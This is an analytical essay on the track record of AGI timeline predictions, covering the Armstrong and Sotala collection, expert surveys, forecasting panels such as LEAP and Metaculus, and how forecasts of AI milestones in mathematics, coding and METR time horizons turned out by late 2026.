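Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Predictions that AGI was 16 to 25 years away were the most common, making up 21 of 62 predictions by supposed experts and 13 of 33 by supposed non-experts. *AI timeline predictions*, a 2012 post about the same collection, excludes predictions more than 75 years ahead and reports that half of the rest are 15 to 30 years ahead. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important and late enough for the predictor to have retired. Another popular theory, that people predict AGI will arrive just in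 time to save them from dying, doesn't seem to be true. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions and found that only 12 were within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known claim was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable both from non-experts' predictions and from the 15 that had already failed. All three groups tended to put AGI about the same number of years away. This fitted psychological research, which has found that people develop good judgement on tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, which is not possible when predicting AGI twenty years ahead.

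The comparison with past failures is weaker than it sounds, even apart from the small number of cases. Suppose someone says "twenty years" every year from 1960 and AGI arrives in 2035. The predictions made up to 2014 give dates that are too early and the one made in 2015 is exactly right, but they all look the same at the time. According to the 2012 post, the resemblance doesn't prove modern experts wrong, though they probably share their predecessors' biases.

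The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It did have a column for how each predictor had arrived at the date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that entry and 33 didn't, the same as the numbers of supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala thought that this column must have been used to separate the two groups.

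Experts who gave a model or an argument had therefore been counted as non-experts, and non-experts who relied on experts had been counted as experts. Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, was in the expert group, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was in the non-expert group. Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were in both, because each had made several predictions and hadn't always justified them in the same way. Grace found only about ten entries obviously in the wrong group, but thought the mix-up was serious enough that nobody should rely on the result.

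Armstrong responded with a new breakdown by occupation:

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the groups look quite different. People who work specifically on AGI are the most optimistic, as might be expected, since someone who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to make a career of it. The numbers are too small for much precision, and we can't tell from them which group is more accurate. Predicted dates still vary widely, and they still cluster 10 to 25 years ahead, except among people outside AI and futurism.

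Even the cluster may partly reflect which forecasters are in the collection. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from it and found that 18 came from a tight-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and another 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives better evidence that credentials are a poor guide, although it also repeats the mistaken comparison. It examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which is usually taken as the start of AI research. The leading people in the field wrote the proposal, and an observer at the time would have had good reason to trust them, but their expectations were wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised AI researchers by criticising their methods in 1965,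 was much closer to the truth. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report unconvincing, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

Armstrong and Sotala's collection contains one early survey, and its respondents were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. It asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, gives the number of people who chose each answer.

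| Answer | Respondents | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 | Nobody chose it |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 | Failed |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 | Failed |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 | Failed |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 | Open |

The median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that almost all later surveys up to that point gave shorter times, typically thirty to forty years. Michie's 63 respondents also greatly outnumber the early optimists, because the collection has only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Most of what people know about the optimism of early AI researchers therefore comes from about a dozen public statements.

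The respondents were more cautious than Simon, but 37 of the 63 (59%) were still wrong. Only 17 of the answers had failed when Grace wrote in January 2015, and the other 20 were fifty-year answers, which expired in 2022. Some of those people may have been further off than they appear, because the poll offered only five answers and someone who expected AGI in 35 years might have chosen 50. The poll also doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were. It took place sixteen years after the Dartmouth workshop, and many researchers had learned by then how hard the problem was, so it can't show what they had expected in 1960.

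A list of famous quotations would make the field look optimistic even if most of its members weren't. People who think AGI is near have more reason to talk about it in public, and bold predictions are much more fun to quote than cautious ones. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon AGI might arrive. Many of the strongest sceptics thought AGI was impossible and so gave no date, which may be why the 2012 post found no prediction from before the 1990s that looked more than fifty years ahead.

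Muehlhauser did find cautious remarks by prominent people. On a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the time, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they came at all. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to think in partnership for perhaps fifteen years before computers could do much of the thinking alone, but added that it might be ten years or 500.

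The AI boom of the early 1980s adds little to the record of failed AGI predictions. It was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated specialists' decisions on narrow problems such as configuring a customer's computer order. Muehlhauser knew of only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Many investors in expert systems were disappointed, but few had expected AGI.

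### Dates that fell due in 2025 and 2026

Musk forecasts AGI within months rather than decades. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quotes Musk's reasoning for his April 2024 forecast that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025. Musk said that the amount of AI hardware was growing at least tenfold every year, that there were many software breakthroughs as well, and that the resulting curve "looks insane".

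Moravec had used a similar argument in 1988. According to the Archive, computing power did grow as he expected, but humanlike abilities hadn't followed by 2010. Armstrong and Sotala point out that more hardware is enough only if AGI needs no new ideas, and that people who extrapolate computing power often don't try to show this. Musk did mention software, but he gave no reason to think that the breakthroughs would be the right ones or would come within twenty months.

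AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known public predictions, marks Musk's forecast as missed. He seems to have moved his date to 2026 during 2025, and then to the end of 2026 or "maybe 2027", but this comes from a podcast host's summary (Sector M31, 2026), which is weak evidence of his exact words.

On 31 August 2026, Musk gave the end of 2027 as his new date, this time for AI that is superhuman at every digital task that doesn't involve "shaping atoms". His date had moved back 24 months in the 28 months since April 2024, so it was only four months closer. Marcus considers this a habit. He argues that Musk's errors always favour his companies' share prices, and that most journalists repeat his dates without mentioning the old ones. That is a good reason to give Musk's predictions little weight, but it isn't evidence about AI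 itself.

Musk sounded more confident in his 2026 forecast than in his 2024 one, even though the earlier forecast had failed. In 2024 he said "my guess" and "probably", whereas in 2026 he said what AI "will be able to" do. The newer forecast is also a little easier to test, because it names the kind of work that AI must do and excludes physical tasks.

Few of the other predictions that fell due in 2025 and 2026 were about AGI. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and counted four as missed, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and one that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The one success was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Only Musk's forecast was about AI that could outdo people in general. The site reports a 20% success rate, but that isn't a useful base rate for AGI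 because it comes from five predictions on different subjects, which the site chose because they were among the most prominent.

The Archive also includes two entries that should be left out of a count of failed AGI dates. One, filed under "AGI", is a 2015 remark by Chris Urmson, then head of Google's driverless-car project, that his team was working to make sure his son wouldn't need a driving licence. The other is a 2016 statement by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, which the Archive lists as a failed AGI prediction due in 2026. Zuckerberg had said that "one of our goals for the next five to ten years" was to do better than people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition. People often set goals they don't expect to reach, so missing a goal isn't the same as getting a forecast wrong.

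### Dates that are still open

Several well-known dates haven't arrived yet, and nobody should count them as failures on the grounds that earlier ones failed.

| Due | Who | Claim | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | 2025 |
| End of 2027 | Elon Musk | AI superhuman at anything digital | 2026 |
| 2029 | Elon Musk | The total computing power of AI exceeds that of all humans | 2024 |
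| 2029 | Ray Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2012 |
| 2033 | Nick Bostrom | Superhuman AI within the first third of the century | 1998 |

These claims vary a lot in difficulty. Kurzweil's could come true without AGI, since a machine that can pass for human in conversation may still be unable to do most jobs. AI Forecast Ledger marks his claim as on track. Musk's claim for 2029 may be impossible to settle, because it was about "sentient compute", and Marcus wrote at the time that he didn't know what that meant. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, described his paper as outlining the case for believing in his date, which commits him to less than a flat prediction would.

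Musk's forecast for the end of 2027 and the example "no AGI by 31 December 2027" could both be wrong, because they use different standards. Musk's forecast requires superhuman performance at everything digital, whereas the full version of the example requires only that AI can do 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. AI could meet the second standard and still be worse than people at some digital work.

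## Predictions that AI would not manage something in time

Every prediction that AGI would not arrive by a year now past was correct, except on the loosest definitions of AGI. Predictions that AI would not manage a particular task by a given year have a much worse record.

As long as AGI doesn't exist, every prediction of "no AGI by year Y" whose deadline has passed is correct, and once AGI exists people will stop making such predictions. The perfect record therefore doesn't show how far away AGI is. It would look the same in December 2026 whether AGI was three months away or a century away. Similarly, someone who says every morning that his old refrigerator won't break down that day still has a perfect record on the evening before it does. The record also doesn't show who has good judgement, because someone who understands AI well gets the same score as someone who says no every year out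 of habit. The absence of AGI after seventy years of research is still evidence that AGI is hard to build, but that evidence doesn't get stronger when more people have predicted the absence.

Predictions that AI will not do particular tasks are more informative than predictions that AGI will not arrive. AI manages some tasks before the deadline and not others, so we can see how often a forecaster was wrong and in which direction. A tally of these predictions can still overstate how often they fail. A prediction that AI will never do something can be proved wrong but not right. A dated prediction can fail early but comes true only when the deadline passes, so a count made in December 2026 of predictions for 2027 will include some failures and no successes.

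### Chess, Go and a word puzzle

Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticism of AI was closer to the truth than the expectations of the field's founders, though he also got some things wrong. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with predicting that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess computers were still a long way off. He also saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people recognise objects through unconscious processes that nobody had programmed. He thought early success in the field repeatedly led to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

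Dreyfus wrongly inferred the limits of digital computers from the limits of the programs of 1965. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that in the long run researchers would have to think about "non-digital automata". A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another later beat the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay. Dreyfus said afterwards that he had never called such achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues don't accept this, because the 1965 paper strongly suggests that he expected progress to stop. He described real obstacles but didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods to overcome them.

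Computers took longer to master the board game Go than chess, partly because it is hard to tell who is ahead in the middle of a Go game. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap, though he said he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Coulom knew the existing programs well, but AlphaGo combined their method of searching through moves with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

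More modest predictions about language models have also proved wrong. In 2023, Jessica Taylor, who publishes a yearly review of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, posed the puzzle of writing a sequence of 20 words in which a word appears twice in a row exactly two times, and three times in a row exactly two times. She thought AI might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at a similar one that was easy for people. She has since marked the prediction as false and says she underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

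### Cotra's forecast for 2026

A numerical forecast also contains a negative prediction, because its upper end implies how far AI probably won't get. One of the best-documented examples concerns the *time horizon*, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is how long a person would need for the software tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

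On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) why she no longer believed her forecast. The longest horizon in January was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought recent progress might have been faster than that, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

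In February, METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Going from five hours to 24 takes about two and a quarter doublings, and more than half of those had happened in the first weeks of the year.

The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A test can't measure how good a model is once it can solve most of the hardest tasks. The lower end of the interval would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, so the figure of 12 hours was weak evidence by itself. But AI agents had recently written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although those tasks had unusually precise specifications.

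Cotra concluded that after ten more months of such progress, agents were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She also wondered whether the measure would still make sense at that length, because a month of programming is often a collection of shorter tasks. If every long project could be divided like that, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some AI systems managing others. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

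METR soon had trouble measuring the best models, and by May its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on these results, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

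If a working week is 40 hours, AI's time horizon reached the top of Cotra's January range with six weeks of the year left. At the current rate it would grow about another 30% by the end of December, to about 52 hours. Her January median was too low, but her March guess of over 100 hours looks too high. The comparison is rough, because METR changed the tasks and mostly estimated how long they take people. Huxiu had reported a time horizon of only about 12 hours for the same model, so the result depends a lot on who measures it and how. Still, one outcome in five should land above a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile, and this one landed only slightly above Cotra's.

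She also overestimated AI's 2025 scores on nearly every benchmark she forecast. The main exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she registered her prediction.

### "Pure fantasy"

Some of the worst negative forecasts have been about mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year, and world-class programmers within one or two. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, although the proof still awaits formal validation. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

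If Schmidt's forecast is taken literally, his year ended two months before the Millennium result. He also didn't define a world-class mathematician, and Marcus could reasonably say that such a person chooses worthwhile questions as well as answering them. But people don't usually call a forecast a fantasy if they think it might be a few months early. Marcus's remark also had no date or probability, so nobody can score it as they can his predictions about specific tasks.

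Some people expected too much from AI in mathematics. jessicata's review includes a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so anyone who predicted that outcome was right, but the same prediction about 2026 would probably have been wrong.

Todd gave a Millennium solution only a 7% chance by December 2027 because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. That was plausible, but the gap turned out to be small. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the kind of curve they were following, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a slow start doesn't mean that later gains will be small.

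Cotra's January predictions included five things she thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to do at the end of 2026. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. If the Millennium Prize proof is correct, it easily meets that standard, unless the help people gave means it wasn't written "from scratch". The others included organising a wedding for 100 guests and making a short film that she couldn't easily tell from a festival entry. She expected about one of the five predictions to fail.

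### A list for the end of 2027

Many sceptics mix predictions about AGI with predictions about particular tasks. Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer, thought *AI 2027* was far too aggressive and published his own predictions for the end of 2027 in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025). The table gives some of them, with their status a year before the deadline.

| Lunt's prediction | Status in December 2026 |
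|---|---|
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Holds so far |
| AI has not taken many jobs, except in a few fields | Holds so far |
| People still use "superintelligence" for something in the future | Holds so far |
| AI can't produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Failed, if mathematics counts |
| People broadly agree that large language models are reaching a plateau | Doubtful, since METR's trend hasn't slowed |
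| AI isn't writing good books | No agreed test |

Lunt based these predictions on his view that language models are good at only one of two kinds of thinking. He called recall and step-by-step logic "shallow" thinking, however complicated it gets. In "deep" thinking, the unconscious mind makes a useful new connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific discovery. He argued that language models are badly built for this because they pass information through a fixed number of layers and can't revise a word once they have produced it. Writing out their reasoning helps, but he thought it was a poor substitute for persistent memory. He acknowledged that he was relying on intuition and couldn't prove any of this.

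Lunt's theory could explain AI's high scores in mathematics competitions, because AI was trained on millions of similar problems. It is much harder to apply to AI's solutions to problems that nobody had solved before. Lunt could reply that a new proof may be a very long combination of familiar steps, but that would mean shallow thinking can achieve far more than he expected. His predictions about jobs and AI research may still come true, though they would need a better explanation.

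### Predictions that held

The most successful negative predictions have been about the economy. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". That same year, the social media user @kimmonismus wrongly predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

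Marcus also correctly predicted that, by the end of 2025, no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had chosen with Miles Brundage. jessicata marks this as correct and thinks AI could perhaps do one of them, a reading comprehension task. A commenter thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do another, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Even counting both, the total would be two, well within Marcus's limit of four.

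Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata checked had overestimated AI. She warns that this partly reflects who makes predictions, because people who make notable claims about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. For example, one forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 37.2%.

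### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

The negative predictions that failed were mostly about tasks with checkable results, such as winning a game of Go, proving a theorem, or writing a program that passes its tests. Checkable results help with training an AI as well as with scoring forecasts. In reinforcement learning, an AI makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success, so it works best when a computer can recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new direction for research.

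METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But AI is improving at this work too. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". METR has too few such tasks to predict how fast AI will keep improving at them.

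Results are similar for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, although two of them lead its index of AI capabilities. The investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons on the work that staff there give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the reported horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

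Naam's comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. Staff may give AI tasks that nobody could do, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, has published less data. One would still expect a large gap, because METR describes its original tasks as self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR compares them to work for a new employee or a contractor who doesn't know the project. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations and other people, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

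Effects on employment and GDP take longer still, because employers have to reorganise work around AI even after it is good enough. Spending on AI can grow much faster. *AI 2027*, which most readers considered extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion. Forecasters could therefore safely predict that AI would have little effect on employment, but not that few people would pay for it.

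"No AGI by 31 December 2027" could be right even if AI passed every test that a computer can mark, because most office jobs also include work that no computer can mark, such as managing people or deciding what to research. The failed predictions about mathematics and coding are weaker evidence about that work. But computers may become able to mark some of it. Strong Go players often chose moves by a feeling that they couldn't fully explain, and AlphaGo learned to judge positions partly from who went on to win. If someone finds an equally reliable way to score research plans, it will be much riskier to predict that AI can't make them.

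## Surveys, forecasting panels and their accuracy

People who predict AGI in public are unlikely to be typical of those who understand AI. Surveys and forecasting panels partly solve this problem, because the organisers decide whom to ask before they know the answers. Many also ask about events only a year or two away, so we can check whether a group that gives a distant date for AGI is good at forecasting AI.

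### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has run four large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest, from 2024, and lists the earlier ones, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when it would be feasible to build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Half of them gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's three points and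 averaged the curves.

On the averaged curve, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

The 10% figure is an uncertain guide to whether AI researchers were 90% confident that HLMI would not arrive by 2027. Half of the respondents mostly gave no opinion on any date before 2033, so their contribution to the figure comes from the shape of the fitted curves. The figure could also reflect the views of a small minority, since the average would be 10% if one researcher in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the other nine gave it no chance. Part of the 10% was for the years 2024 to 2026, so the same curve now gives less than 10% for the time that remains. However, HLMI includes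 physical work, and the researchers might have given a higher chance to AI that only had to do office jobs.

Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases the concern, but within each group, people who find AGI interesting could still have been more likely to respond.

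### One event with two dates

Some respondents instead estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts calls this full automation of labor. The answers to the two questions were about seventy years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

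| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

This is a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all occupations.

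The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published figure of 2047 combines the two results.

Framing also affects the near-term forecasts. The occupation question produced a 10% chance by 2037 rather than 2027, so the same survey supports 90% or considerably higher confidence that full automation won't be feasible by 2027, depending on which question is used. Nobody has shown which answer is closer to what the researchers believe, and many of them may not have had a settled belief before the survey.

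Estimates of very small probabilities can be especially sensitive to the format of the question. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples. Part of the dispute about AGI by the end of 2027 is whether the chance is 2% or 0.01%, and untrained respondents' answers probably can't settle that.

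### How the researchers' milestones turned out

The early surveys were fairly accurate on particular tasks. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's 32 milestones with what had happened and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. AI had begun writing high school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or master the game *Angry Birds*. If anything, the researchers thought they had been too optimistic in 2016. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about again in 2022 and 2023, they gave 15 a later date than before.

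The December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, already looks inaccurate. Its median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one 21 months after the survey. A researcher with that median who assumed the same chance every year would have given AI only about a 4% chance of solving one that soon.

The surveys seem to have got the order of events wrong as well as the speed, so the apparent early solution of a famous mathematics problem does not mean that HLMI will also arrive decades early. Respondents in 2023 gave 2047 as the 50% date for HLMI, earlier than the date respondents in 2024 gave for the mathematics problem. If that order had been right, AI able to solve such a problem would already be able to do all or nearly all human jobs. Instead, AI seems to have solved one while it still struggled with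 ordinary office work. Researchers had expected such a problem to be one of the last things AI would manage, but it was apparently much easier for AI, relative to other tasks, than they thought.

### Superforecasters and specialists

Expertise in AI doesn't make someone good at assigning probabilities, so the Forecasting Research Institute also questions *superforecasters*, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Between June and October 2022, it ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity for 169 superforecasters and specialists, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

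The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post about the tournament's results. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. That question depends on Bostrom's opinion, but a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance can hardly have thought AGI likely by 2027.

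By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all subjects, including climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores AI later achieved.

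| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives a likelihood ratio of between two and three and a half for each test, in favour of the specialists' view of AI. The same improvement in language models raised all three scores, so the results aren't independent, and the combined ratio is probably closer to that of a single test than to the figure of about 17 that comes from multiplying all three. Still, the superforecasters' excellent record on geopolitics didn't carry over to AI.

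Their views have changed a lot since then. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to LEAP, its regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that AGI will be recognised before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. The definitions differ, so 2060 and 2047 aren't strictly comparable. But the institute also asked the panel the same question twice, nine months apart, about how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity counts as level 8. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as far as experts, who moved from 7.86 to 8.06.

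### Why LEAP's answer for 2027 is unknown

LEAP's experts gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, without assuming that it arrives before 2100. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of that 20% falls before the end of 2027.

If the 20% were spread evenly from the spring of 2026 to the end of 2039, each year would get about 1.5 percentage points, and the chance of AGI before 2028 would be around 2.5%. But experts who think AGI needs several more inventions would put almost none of the 20% before 2028, while those who expect AGI either soon or much later might put half of it there. Since all of these patterns fit the same 20%, the figures show only that the chance by the end of 2027 is below 20%.

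The experts also disagreed a lot, which the median does not show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. A panel with a cautious median can therefore include many people who think AGI is close, although the vast majority of this panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did.

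The wording of LEAP's questions has caused a separate argument. In the panel's first survey, respondents read three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match when the time came. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

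A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that no one does. Both could answer 23%, although the first expects no rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording in the report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

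The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. But it still asks about agreement, so an expert who expects AGI in 2035, followed by three years of argument about whether it is AGI, should answer 2038. That delay hardly matters for a median of 2050, but it matters a great deal for a forecast for 2027, because a system finished that autumn would have very little time to convince a majority.

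### Metaculus and the people who use it

The forecasting site Metaculus publishes a continuously updated median of its users' forecasts, rather than a survey every year or two. Anyone can take part, and users can change their forecasts at any time and are scored on their accuracy. The site's two main AGI questions cover "weakly general" AI and, with harder tests, "general" AI.

When The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. It then began to move later, while the forecast for the harder question moved separately.

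| When | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | February 2027 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In late 2026, the Metaculus median for the arrival of general AI was 15 April 2030, within two weeks of where it had been almost two years before. In between, it had moved three and a half years later and then back. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, offers one explanation for the move to later dates. Many people had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would become good at everything else, because earlier training to follow instructions had generalised in that way. During 2025 it became clear that the new models still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. The median's quick return suggests that it depends a good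 deal on recent news, so anyone who quotes it should say which month the figure is from.

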